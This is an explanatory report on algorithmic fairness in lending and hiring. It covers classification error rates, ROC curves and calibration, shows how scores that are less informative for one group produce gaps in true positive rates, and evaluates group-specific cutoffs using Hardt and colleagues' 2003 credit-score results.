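# Equalising true positive rates with separate cutoffs when a score is informative for only one group

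## Scores, cutoffs and the several gaps between groups

A score is a number that a lender, employer, hospital or school assigns to each applicant, higher when a good outcome looks more likely. Applicants who score at or above a cutoff get the loan, job, treatment or place, and those below it do not. For example, Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders, required a credit score of at least 620 in its automated system until November 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* describes the replacement, a cutoff on the company's own estimate of risk.

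Scores predict better for some groups than for others. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, give the examples of hospitals, where the quality of medical histories differs between demographic groups, and research funding, where a newly appointed academic is harder to judge than an established one. If a score separates good prospects from bad ones in one group but not in another, a single cutoff will usually accept good prospects from the two groups at different rates. A decision-maker can respond by giving each group its own cutoff so that those rates match, or by gathering more information about the group that the score predicts poorly. Whether either response reduces disparity depends on which of several precisely defined disparities is meant.

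### One hundred loan applicants

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, of whom 60 would repay and 40 would default. Those who would repay are the qualified applicants, and their share, 60 per cent, is the base rate. The lender cannot tell who would repay, but has a score for each applicant, which takes one of four values.

| Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
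| 0.8 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The lender sets the cutoff at 0.8 and so accepts 50 people. Every applicant now falls into one of four boxes.

| | Would repay | Would default | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 42 (true positives) | 8 (false positives) | 50 |
| Refused | 18 (false negatives) | 32 (true negatives) | 50 |

No real lender could fill in the lower row, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers have to estimate it, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia did for the study behind its *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*.

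The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the lender accepts, here 42 of 60, or 70 per cent. The false negative rate is the remaining 30 per cent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom the lender accepts, here 8 of 40, or 20 per cent. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of accepted applicants who are qualified, here 42 of 50, or 84 per cent. The acceptance rate is 50 of 100, or 50 per cent.

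TPR and PPV have the same numerator, 42, and people often confuse them. An applicant who would repay cares about the TPR, since it is that person's chance of getting the loan. The lender's profit depends more directly on the PPV, since it is the share of approved applicants who repay.

In lending, "positive" naturally means repayment, but much of the literature uses it for the bad outcome. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, notes that this is common in models of loan default, where it swaps false positives with false negatives. The same is true of work on criminal justice, where a "false positive" is typically someone wrongly labelled dangerous.

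The score in the table is also calibrated. Of the people who score 0.9, 90 per cent repay; of those who score 0.4, 40 per cent do; and the same holds for every other score in the table. When there are several groups, a calibrated score has to meet this condition within each of them. Calibration concerns each value of the score separately, whereas PPV describes everyone accepted, whatever their score. Suppose two groups have calibrated scores and the cutoff is 0.8. If all the accepted members of one group score 0.9 and all the accepted members of the other score 0.8, their PPVs are 90 and 80 per cent. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a well-calibrated score can still have unequal PPVs at a given cutoff.

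### An identity that links the rates

These rates are not free to vary independently. Start from the TPR, which is the number of true positives divided by the number of qualified applicants, and bring in the number accepted and the total number of applicants:

TPR = (true positives ÷ accepted) × (accepted ÷ all) ÷ (qualified ÷ all)

The counts of accepted people and of all applicants cancel, so the equation holds. But the three fractions on the right are quantities that already have names:

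TPR = PPV × acceptance rate ÷ base rate

The true positive rate equals PPV × acceptance rate ÷ base rate, which for the loan table is 0.84 × 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) derives this identity from Bayes' rule, along with a matching identity for unqualified applicants: FPR = (1 − PPV) × acceptance rate ÷ (1 − base rate). In the loan table, the FPR is 0.16 × 0.50 ÷ 0.40 = 0.20.

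With a fixed base rate, a group's TPR can rise only if the lender accepts more of the group or picks more accurately among its members. If two groups have the same PPV, their TPRs match only when the lender accepts each group at a rate proportional to its base rate.

Suppose only 30 per cent of a second group would repay, and the lender achieves the same 84 per cent PPV there. To give this group a TPR of 70 per cent, the lender must accept 25 per cent of it, half the acceptance rate of the original group. The FPR is then 0.16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.70, or just under 6 per cent, against 20 per cent in the original group, so the two groups have equal PPVs and TPRs but different FPRs. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a decision rule with equal PPVs cannot also have equal TPRs and equal FPRs.

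The identity holds for any way of choosing applicants, including a coin toss, so we cannot use it to decide which of the rates should be equal.

### Moving the cutoff

The cutoff of 0.8 was only one choice. The same score gives the lender four ways of accepting somebody:

| Lowest score accepted | Accepted | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 30% | 5% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 70% | 20% | 84% |
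| 0.4 | 80 | 90% | 65% | 67.5% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots each pair of rates as a point, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, and joins the points, starting from the corner where the lender accepts nobody. Lowering the cutoff moves the lender up and to the right along the curve, because it accepts more qualified borrowers and more defaulters. A good score's curve rises steeply at first, because the applicants with the highest scores are mostly qualified.

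The area under the curve (AUC) condenses all this into one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who would repay has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who would default, with a tie counting as half. The loan table has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. The repayer scores higher in 1,620 of them and ties in 480, so the AUC is (1,620 + 240) / 2,400 = 0.775. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical testing, equivalently describes the AUC as the average TPR over all possible FPRs.

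Neither axis of the plot depends on the base rate, since each rate is calculated within only the qualified or only the unqualified. A group with many defaulters can therefore have an excellent ROC curve. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) stress this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* when they compare the curves of racial groups for American credit scores. A lower curve means that the score predicts less well for that group, and is not evidence that its members repay less often.

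### Informative, weak and uninformative scores

A score is informative about a group to the extent that it separates the group's qualified members from its unqualified ones. Suppose the lender replaces the score in the first table with a cruder one for the same 100 people. Sixty of them score 0.7, and 42 of those would repay; the other 40 score 0.45, and 18 of those would repay. Or suppose the lender has no way to tell the applicants apart and gives everyone the base rate, 0.6. A cutoff on that last score accepts either everyone or no one, so a lender who wants to accept only some applicants has to choose them by lottery. The table compares the three scores at the same TPR, with average results for the lottery.

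| Score | AUC | Accepted | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative (four values) | 0.775 | 50 | 70% | 20% | 84% |
| Weak (0.7 or 0.45) | 0.625 | 60 | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| Uninformative (all 0.6) | 0.5 | 70 | 70% | 70% | 60% |

With the uninformative score, TPR and FPR are equal whatever share the lender accepts, so the ROC curve is the diagonal. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* describes the ROC curve of a useless medical test as a 45-degree line with an AUC of 0.5; a perfect test has an AUC of 1. The PPV of the uninformative score always equals the base rate.

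All three scores are calibrated, so calibration does not guarantee that a score is good. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call the score that gives everyone the base rate "not a particularly informative risk assignment". Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) give a more harmful example in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. A bank could score applicants on their neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the score is calibrated for both groups, but the bank can still use it to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas.

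A score can also be uninformative without being calibrated. If applicants were given random scores spread from 0 to 1, 60 per cent of people would repay at every score, and the lender would still be on the diagonal.

### What "disparity" can mean

Hardt and colleagues proposed two requirements from which much of the later debate starts. Equal opportunity requires groups to have the same TPR, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. It places no condition on people who would default. Equalised odds also requires the same FPR. On a plot with one ROC curve per group, equal opportunity puts the groups at the same height, while equalised odds puts them at the same point. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) records other names for equalised odds, including "disparate mistreatment" and "conditional procedure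 accuracy equality".

But a gap in TPR is only one candidate. Someone who complains of a disparity between two groups may mean any of these:

- A gap in TPR: qualified people in one group have a worse chance of acceptance.
- A gap in FPR: unqualified people in one group have a better chance of acceptance.
- A gap in PPV: acceptance is a less reliable sign of being qualified in one group, so more of its accepted members go on to fail.
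- A gap in acceptance rate: one group gets fewer loans per head, whoever would have repaid. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) points out that this rate mixes TPR and FPR in proportions that the base rate fixes, so it can differ even where both error rates agree.
- A gap in harm: the decisions leave one group worse off.

Harm is the hardest of these to determine because it depends on the consequences of each mistake. Chouldechova works out a simple case in sentencing, where defendants above a risk cutoff get the maximum penalty and the rest get the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups equals the gap in their rates of wrongful high-risk labels multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. The same gap in rates can therefore cause trivial or serious harm, depending on the penalties. In lending,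 both kinds of mistake hurt the applicant. A false negative means a good borrower is refused the loan, while a false positive can lead to aggressive debt collection, court action and a damaged credit record, as the Philadelphia Fed notes.

The best-known dispute in this field was over which gap between groups to measure. COMPAS is a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the Florida data that Chouldechova re-examined, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a label that is equally reliable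 for both groups must have different error rates for each.

Narrowing the gap between groups on one measure can widen it on another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and two groups, A and B, whose base rates are 50 and 30 per cent. At a common cutoff of 0.5, the PPVs are close, at 73.1 per cent for A and 68.5 per cent for B, but the TPRs are 71.8 and 47.4 per cent and the FPRs 26.7 and 9.3 per cent. Lowering group B's cutoff to 0.3 raises its TPR to 73.4 per cent and its FPR to 26.9 per cent, both close to group A's. By the identity above, its PPV falls to about 54 per cent, which widens the PPV gap from under five percentage points to about nineteen.

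Experiments on real data give less consistent results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) covers eight evaluations of methods that adjust decisions after a model has produced its scores. For one model of student outcomes, a correction aimed at equalised odds cut the gap in error rates by 64 per cent, but a correction aimed at acceptance rates cut that gap by only 9 per cent. For a model built on medical survey data, the corresponding figures were 12 and 81 per cent. In one case the gap in acceptance rates tripled. Some of the measured gaps also depend heavily on very small groups. One COMPAS model's gap in error rates was 1.0, the largest possible, but fell to 0.296 without two groups that had seven members and one member in the test data.

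The question "do separate cutoffs reduce disparity?" is too vague to answer. A more precise question is how choosing a separate cutoff for each group to equalise TPRs affects the gaps in FPR, PPV, acceptance rate and harm when the score is informative about one group and weak or useless for the other. A second question is whether a better score for the latter group would move those gaps in the same direction.

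## Why a common cutoff gives groups different true positive rates

When a lender applies one cutoff to everybody, qualified applicants from two groups can have different chances of getting a loan. A difference in the groups' average ability to repay is enough to cause this gap in TPR, and so is a score that is more informative about one group than the other. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (Reich, 2021) gives a model that covers both.

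### Scores as predictions

Every applicant in the model has an ability, A. In lending this is the capacity to repay, and an applicant whose ability is above zero is qualified. The lender cannot see A, but it has data on each applicant, such as income and debts, and uses them to make the best available prediction. That prediction is the score, S. It equals the average ability of all the people who share the applicant's data. Ability is then the prediction plus whatever the data left out:

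A = S + ε

The error ε averages zero at every value of the score. The variance of ability is therefore the variance of the scores plus the variance of the errors, and scores are less spread out than abilities. Reich measures how much less with the ratio

γ = Var(S) ÷ Var(A) = Var(S) ÷ (Var(S) + Var(ε))

This is the share of the variance in ability that the score captures, from 0 for an uninformative score to 1 for a perfect one.

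A low γ makes scores bunch around the average. A lender who knows nothing useful about an applicant can do no better than predict the average, and each useful fact justifies moving the prediction away from it. If the facts are few or weak, nearly all predictions stay close to the average, even for people whose ability is far from it.

To say where a person of a given ability can expect to score, Reich adds two assumptions. Scores and errors follow normal distributions (bell curves) within each group, and the data account for the whole difference in average ability between the groups. Each group's scores then centre on that group's own mean, μ. When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one rises in a straight line with the other, and the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. The covariance of S and A is just Var(S), because A is S plus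 an unrelated error. The slope is therefore Var(S) ÷ Var(A), or γ, which gives

E[S | A = a, group] = μ + γ(a − μ) = (1 − γ)μ + γa

The expected score is a weighted average of a person's ability and their group's mean. All the weight is on ability if the score is perfectly informative, and on the group mean if it is uninformative.

### Different averages, equally informative scores

Reich's main example has a group H with mean ability 0 and a group L with mean ability −1. The variances of the scores and of the errors are all 1, so γ is one half in both groups. With these figures, 50 per cent of H and 24 per cent of L are qualified. Reich has in mind groups held back by past disadvantage, such as underfunded schools or poor access to well-paid jobs, so the difference in means is real.

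Among applicants with an ability of 1, the expected score is 0.5 for those from H and 0 for those from L. The difference is (1 − γ)(μ_H − μ_L), or half a point, at every level of ability.

The score is accurate in the sense that matters to the lender, since applicants who score 0.5 have an average ability of 0.5 in both groups. But whenever prediction is imperfect and the group means differ, a score that is accurate in this sense gives equally able applicants different scores on average, depending on their group. The disparity is therefore visible to qualified applicants, who compare people of equal ability, but not to the lender, who compares people with equal scores.

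To get the TPRs we need the share of qualified applicants who reach the cutoff. An applicant with score s is qualified if the error does not drag ability below zero, which has probability Φ(s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score of 1 thus corresponds to an 84 per cent chance of being qualified, and a score of −1 to a 16 per cent chance, in either group. Adding up over all scores above a cutoff c, and dividing by the share of the group that is qualified, gives a tidy answer for group H:

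TPR of H = 1 − Φ(c)²

At a cutoff of 1 this is 1 − 0.841², or 29.2 per cent. There is no such simple formula for group L, but numerical integration shows that 2.06 per cent of its members are both qualified and above the cutoff. Dividing by the 23.98 per cent who are qualified gives a true positive rate of 8.6 per cent. A qualified applicant from H is therefore more than three times as likely to get the loan as a qualified applicant from L.

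The pull towards the group mean explains only part of this. Qualified members of L also have lower average ability than qualified members of H (0.83 compared with 1.13), because group L has fewer people of high ability. The average score of the qualified is 0.564 in H and −0.084 in L, a difference of 0.648. The pull towards different means contributes 0.5 of that, and the difference in ability among the qualified contributes the rest.

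### Selective and lenient cutoffs

The size of the gap depends heavily on where the lender puts the cutoff. Reich borrows two terms from earlier work on discrimination: a "cherry-picking" market, where a high cutoff admits only the best prospects, and a "lemon-dropping" market, where a low cutoff excludes only the worst. Her illustrations use cutoffs of 1 and −1, and the table adds two more.

| Cutoff | TPR of H | TPR of L | Gap in points | Ratio |
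|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 97.5% | 88.0% | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 75.0% | 45.1% | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 29.2% | 8.6% | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 0.6% | 3.9 | 8.1 |

When the cutoff is lenient, nearly every qualified person is accepted, so the groups' true positive rates can't differ much. In *The Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, another version of the same paper, Reich (2023) therefore calls the effect "relatively muted" in lemon-dropping markets, where most applicants are accepted.

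A selective cutoff hurts group L more because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster the further it is from the mean. A cutoff of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean score in H and two above the mean in L, so the lender accepts about 16 per cent of H and 2.3 per cent of L, a ratio of seven to one. A cutoff of 2 is two standard deviations above the mean in H and three in L, and the ratio rises to about seventeen to one. The same one-point disadvantage therefore reduces L's acceptance rate by a larger proportion as the cutoff rises.

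As the cutoff rises, the ratio of the two TPRs increases throughout the table, but the difference between them peaks at about 31 percentage points, at a cutoff near 0.25. The difference then shrinks because a very selective lender rejects almost everyone, qualified or not. A regulator who tracked only the difference could conclude that moving the cutoff from 0 to 2 had nearly closed the gap, even though qualified members of L had gone from being three-fifths as likely to be approved as qualified members of H to one-eighth as likely.

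### The same average, unequal information

Suppose the groups have the same distribution of ability, with mean 0 and variance 2, and differ only in how well the score predicts it. In the strong-score group, γ is still one-half, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1. In the weak-score group, γ is one-eighth, so the standard deviation is 0.5. Half of each group is qualified.

At a cutoff of 1, the TPR is 29 per cent in the strong-score group and about 4 per cent in the weak-score group. The weak-score group has qualified people, but their predictions are too close to the average to clear a high cutoff. At a cutoff of −1, being close to the average helps them, because almost nobody in the weak-score group has a prediction below the cutoff. The group's TPR is 99 per cent, against 97 per cent in the strong-score group. Its FPR is also higher, at 96 per cent against 71 per cent, because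 the lender can't identify the group's bad prospects any better than its good ones.

When the groups differ only in how informative the score is, which group has the lower TPR depends on the cutoff. In Reich's example, by contrast, the groups had different means and equal γ, and L had the lower TPR at every cutoff.

The cutoff in these figures is on predicted ability. Many lenders use a cutoff on predicted probability, such as the calibrated scores in the loan table, which makes the difference in TPR between the groups larger. A predicted ability of 1 corresponds to an 84 per cent chance of being qualified in the strong-score group but only 78 per cent in the weak-score group, because the prediction errors are larger in that group. A lender who required an 84 per cent chance from everyone would need a predicted ability of 1.32 from the weak-score group, and that group's TPR would drop below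 1 per cent.

If γ falls to zero, everyone in the weak-score group has the same score, like the loan applicants who all scored 0.6, so the group's TPR is either 100 or 0 per cent. With the means still at 0, a cutoff of 0.1 excludes the whole weak-score group but admits 71 per cent of the qualified people in the strong-score group. A cutoff of −0.1 admits the whole weak-score group and 79 per cent of the qualified people in the strong-score group. Lowering the cutoff by just 0.2 therefore turns a gap of 71 points against the weak-score group into a gap of 21 points in its favour.

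*Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) describes almost the same case in employment. In its example, black and white workers have identical distributions of skill, but a test predicts skill perfectly for white workers and not at all for black workers. Employers hire only people whose predicted skill is above the overall average. Half the white workers get jobs and no black workers do, even though the employers have no prejudice and follow the predictions.

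Aigner and Cain explained why selection matters by first imagining that employers hired everyone and paid each worker according to predicted skill. A test that was less reliable for black workers would lower pay for the most skilled of them and raise it for the least skilled, and the two effects would cancel, leaving average pay equal between black and white workers. With a hiring cutoff, the effects no longer cancel, because the test would still lower pay for the most skilled black workers, but the least skilled, who would have benefited, would not be hired. Aigner and Cain thought the example fitted college admissions better than the labour market, and they cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American entrance exam, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students.

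### Raw test scores spread out instead of bunching

So far we have assumed that the score is a best prediction. An exam mark, by contrast, is a direct but noisy measurement of ability. The economists who first studied these questions started from such measurements.

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compares an employer to a traveller in a strange town who makes a rule of never eating at the hotel. Sometimes the hotel would have served the better dinner, but the rule is sensible if the hotel is usually worse and checking the alternatives is expensive. In the same way, an employer may use race or sex as a stand-in for facts that would cost too much to collect, without any distaste for the people concerned. Phelps's employer also has a test result for each applicant, which in the notation used here is

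raw score = A + noise

In Aigner and Cain's model, noise adds to the variance of the score, so a bad test spreads scores more widely around the mean than true ability. Reich contrasts this with her own score, which is a best prediction of ability and, when the data are bad, varies less than true ability around the same mean.

An employer who knows how reliable the test is will not take raw scores at face value. Aigner and Cain show that the best prediction from a raw score is

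predicted ability = (1 − γ)μ + γ × raw score

where γ is now the reliability of the test, meaning the variance of ability divided by the variance of the raw scores. Averaged over the noise, a person of ability a gets a prediction of (1 − γ)μ + γa, which is the formula Reich derives. If employers make this correction for each group, raw scores become best predictions, and the earlier results all apply. If they skip it and put the cutoff on the raw score, a difference in reliability has the opposite effect.

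Ability again has mean 0 and variance 2 in both groups, and the score's reliability is one half in the strong-score group and one-eighth in the weak-score group. The noise variances are therefore 2 and 14, and the standard deviations of the raw scores are 2 and 4. In the strong-score group, a raw score of 2 predicts an ability of 1, so a raw-score cutoff of 2 and a predicted-ability cutoff of 1 accept the same people. In the weak-score group, a raw score of 2 predicts an ability of only 0.25, and a prediction of 1 requires a raw score of 8.

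| Cutoff | TPR, strong-score group | TPR, weak-score group, cutoff on prediction | TPR, weak-score group, cutoff on raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (prediction 1, raw score 2) | 29% | 4% | 41% |
| Low (prediction −1, raw score −2) | 97% | 99% | 79% |

When the cutoff on raw scores is high, noise puts many members of the weak-score group above it. The group's acceptance rate is 31 per cent, against 16 per cent in the other group, and its TPR is also higher. Decisions about the group are less accurate, with an FPR of 21 per cent against 2.5 per cent and a PPV of 66 per cent against 92 per cent. When the cutoff is low, noise puts qualified members of the weak-score group below it, and the group has the lower TPR.

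Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, prove the corresponding result for acceptance rates. In their model, the groups have identical normal distributions of quality, and the decision-maker picks the candidates with the highest noisy estimates, regardless of group. The group with less noise has the lower acceptance rate when there are places for fewer than half of the candidates, and the higher rate when there are places for more than half. They give inexperience as one source of unequal noise. A recruiter of top executives, they suggest, will have seen few women in the job and may judge female candidates less precisely without thinking any worse of them. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, lists 31 patterns that a single model of fallible judges can reproduce, including one in which a raw-score cutoff admits too many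 people from a noisier group.

A person's raw score depends on ability and luck, not on the group mean, so two people of equal ability, tested equally reliably, have the same chance of passing a common cutoff on raw scores. But when group means differ, people from different groups with equal raw scores are not equally able on average. Arbuzov gives this gap at the cutoff, when the judges are unbiased, as (1 − reliability) × the difference in group means. With a reliability of one half and means of 0 for H and −1 for L, members of L who just pass are on average half a point less able than members of H who just pass. A common cutoff on best predictions removes the gap by holding everyone to the same expected ability, but people of equal ability from different groups then have different chances of passing. When group means differ, an imperfect score cannot both give equally able people equal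 chances and hold everyone to the same expected ability.

Knowing that a score is noisier for one group is therefore not enough to predict which group will have the higher true positive rate. The answer also depends on whether someone has already corrected the score for its noise. A credit score fitted to repayment records is close to a best prediction, at least for the population as a whole, while an exam with a fixed pass mark is a raw measurement. Plenty of real scores will fall between the two, for instance when a company fits one formula to everybody and so corrects the noisier group's data too little.

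### Hiding the group from the decision-maker

Deleting race, sex or any other group label from the file greatly reduces the gap in true positive rates (TPRs) in one situation. Suppose an employer has a test of reliability one half, the means of groups H and L are 0 and −1, and the employer wants a predicted ability of at least 1. An employer who can see the group will require a raw score of 2 from members of H and 3 from members of L, because L's lower mean lowers its members' predicted ability. The TPRs are then 29 per cent for H and 9 per cent for L. Without the label, an employer who kept the pass mark of 2 would have to apply it to everyone, and L's TPR would rise to about 23 per cent. Most of the gap would disappear, and the rest would reflect the smaller number of highly able people in L.

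That remedy relies on the label being the only thing in the file that distinguishes the groups, which Reich argues is unusual. Lenders rarely suppose that a demographic characteristic itself makes people default. They suppose that members of some groups have lower incomes or fewer assets, and the file includes those facts for good reason. If such facts explain the whole difference in average ability between the groups, the best prediction from the file is the same with or without the label. Removing the label then changes neither the cutoff nor who is accepted, so the TPRs stay at 29 and 9 per cent.

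If the file explains only part of the difference between the groups, deleting the label removes some of the TPR gap, because the groups' mean scores are then closer together than their true means. If nothing in the file is related to group membership, the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Reich's case against deletion therefore depends on the empirical premise that useful data are usually correlated with group membership. The premise held in her survey of American households, where a model that did not use education still gave less-educated people a lower TPR at every cutoff.

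Deleting the group label does even less to fix unequal information. If files contain little information about the members of one group, hiding the label adds none, and the predictions for those members stay bunched around the average. With raw scores, deletion can cause a different harm, because an employer needs the label to know which scores to discount for unreliability. In Emelianov and colleagues' model, the decision-maker cannot see group membership, which lets noise determine how many people are selected from each group.

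Reich's theorem states what removing the gap requires. It assumes only some uncertainty in both groups and a lower base rate in L, so it does not depend on bell curves or on how the decisions are made. For qualified members of L to have at least as good a chance of acceptance as qualified members of H, L must make up a larger share of the people accepted than of the people qualified, or the decisions about L must be more accurate, or both. More accurate means that L's PPV is at least as high as H's and that its negative predictive value, the share of refused applicants who are unqualified, is higher.

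The proof uses the identity TPR = PPV × acceptance rate ÷ base rate. If L is not over-represented among those accepted, its acceptance rate divided by its base rate is no higher than the same ratio in H. If L's PPV is also lower, its TPR must be lower. A matching argument for refused applicants covers the negative predictive value.

Meeting the condition on representation does not guarantee equal TPRs. Suppose H and L are equally large in Reich's example, so that L makes up 32 per cent of all qualified applicants. At a cutoff of 1, L makes up only 13 per cent of the people accepted, and the theorem's conclusion follows. At a cutoff of −1, L is over-represented at 37 per cent of those accepted, but its TPR is still 88 per cent, against 97.5 per cent for H. To close the gap with the same data, a lender has to increase L's share further, most directly by giving L a lower cutoff than H.

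## How separate cutoffs equalise true positive rates, and what they cannot change

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues gave a general method for working out how much lower L's cutoff should be, and it works with any existing score. The lender keeps the model that produces the score and changes only the step that turns the score into a decision.

### From a curve to a cutoff

To set the cutoffs, a lender needs the score, group and outcome of each person in a sample of past cases. It does not need their income, debts or the other details behind the score. The calculation uses totals, such as how many qualified members of a group scored 650, so an organisation could run it without exposing individual records. To decide on a new applicant, the lender needs only that person's score and group.

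Outcomes are the hardest of the three to obtain. A group's ROC curve covers low cutoffs as well as high ones, so the sample has to include people with low scores, whom lenders mostly refuse. The outcomes also have to be recorded accurately. If a bank records defaults more diligently in one neighbourhood than in another, the method will equalise incorrect rates.

The lender draws one ROC curve for each group and a horizontal line at the target TPR. The line meets each curve at one point, which gives the cutoff for that group. These cutoffs give every group the target TPR, however many groups there are.

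If scores are continuous, each curve climbs from 0 to 100 per cent without a jump, so a horizontal line at any TPR will meet it. One fixed cutoff per group is therefore enough, without a random draw. If scores take only a few values, the line can pass between two points. In the table of 100 loan applicants, the only TPRs above zero that a fixed cutoff could give were 30, 70, 90 and 100 per cent. To reach 80 per cent, the lender would have to accept everyone who scores 0.8 or more, plus half of the 30 applicants who score 0.4, chosen by lot. On average, the draw adds 6 repayers and 9 defaulters, which brings the TPR to 80 per cent and the FPR to 42.5 per cent, halfway along the straight line between two neighbouring points on the curve.

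### Finding the cheapest target

The lender can equalise the TPRs at any target from 0 to 100 per cent, so it needs a reason to prefer one. Hardt and colleagues assign a loss to each false positive and each false negative and choose the target with the lowest total loss.

Half of the applicants in both the strong-score and weak-score groups from the previous section are qualified, but the score captures half of the variance in ability in the first group and only one-eighth in the second. Suppose that 100 people apply from each group and that both kinds of mistake cost the same. A lender that ignores the TPR gap would accept everyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, by setting a cutoff of 0 on predicted ability in both groups. It would make 63.5 mistakes on average, with TPRs of 75 per cent in the strong-score group and 61.5 per cent in the weak-score group, and FPRs of 25 and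 38.5 per cent. The table shows the results if the lender instead equalises the TPRs.

| Target TPR | Cutoff, strong-score group | Cutoff, weak-score group | FPR, strong-score group | FPR, weak-score group | Mistakes per 200 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.34 | 0.02 | 14% | 37% | 65.3 |
| 65% | 0.23 | −0.04 | 17% | 42% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 0.12 | −0.11 | 20% | 48% | 64.0 |
| 75% | 0.00 | −0.18 | 25% | 54% | 64.3 |
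| 80% | −0.13 | −0.26 | 31% | 60% | 65.3 |

The lender makes the fewest mistakes when the target TPR is about 71 per cent. At that target, an applicant from the strong-score group needs a 54 per cent chance of being qualified to be approved, and an applicant from the weak-score group needs 46 per cent. Closing the TPR gap of 13.5 percentage points adds only half a mistake per 200 applicants. But the FPRs are now 21 and 48 per cent, so the FPR gap has doubled from 13.5 points to 27.

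As a lender lowers a cutoff, each extra point of TPR brings in more unqualified people than the point before it, so the total cost falls to a single minimum and then rises. Hardt and colleagues use this to find the minimum by ternary search, without trying every target. The search compares the costs at two targets, one-third and two-thirds of the way along the range, discards the outer third next to the target with the higher cost, and repeats. Twenty rounds narrow a range of 100 percentage points to about 0.03 points.

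### Requiring both error rates to match

Equalised odds requires all groups to be at the same point on the plot. Fixed cutoffs can achieve this only where the groups' curves meet. Two curves may cross at a useful point, but three or more rarely all share a point other than the corners, where the lender accepts everyone or no one.

By choosing at random between two cutoffs for a group, a lender can reach any point on the straight line between the two corresponding points on the group's curve. The lender can therefore reach every point between the curve and the diagonal. It can reach the same point for all the groups only if that point lies on or under every group's curve. The group with the lowest curve at that point therefore limits what the lender can achieve for all of them, and the lender has to make its decisions about the other groups less accurate until they match.

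In the example above, both groups can reach the weak-score group's original point at a cutoff of 0, with a TPR of 61.5 per cent and an FPR of 38.5 per cent, and no other point they can both reach gives fewer total mistakes. To bring the strong-score group down to this point, the lender could accept everyone with at least an 87 per cent chance of being qualified, refuse everyone with less than a 13 per cent chance, and toss a coin for everyone in between. That means tossing a coin for 73 per cent of the group, the smallest share possible for any lottery between two cutoffs that reaches this point. Total mistakes rise to 77, from 64 when only the TPRs had to match, and the weak-score group is no better off than under the common cutoff.

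Allowing a small difference between the groups' rates sometimes removes the need for a lottery. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives an example in which each group can have a fixed cutoff if the rates may differ by up to five percentage points. The curves in this report's example are too far apart for such a small tolerance to remove the lottery.

### The credit scores of 2003

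Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores ranged from 300 to 850, and the people were grouped as Asian, black, Hispanic or white non-Hispanic. Anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months counted as a defaulter.

They imagined a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting, which corresponded to the score of 620 then in common use. For this lender, a false positive costs 82 ÷ 18, or about 4.6, times as much as a false negative. They then calculated the highest profit the lender could make under each rule, as a share of what it could make with no fairness rule.

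| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
| Common cutoff ("race blind") | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity (same TPR) | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds (same TPR and FPR) | 80.2% |
| Same acceptance rate ("demographic parity") | 69.8% |

With the common cutoff, black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than their white or Asian counterparts. Equal opportunity removed that gap at a cost of 7.2 per cent of the maximum profit, compared with 30.2 per cent for equal acceptance rates.

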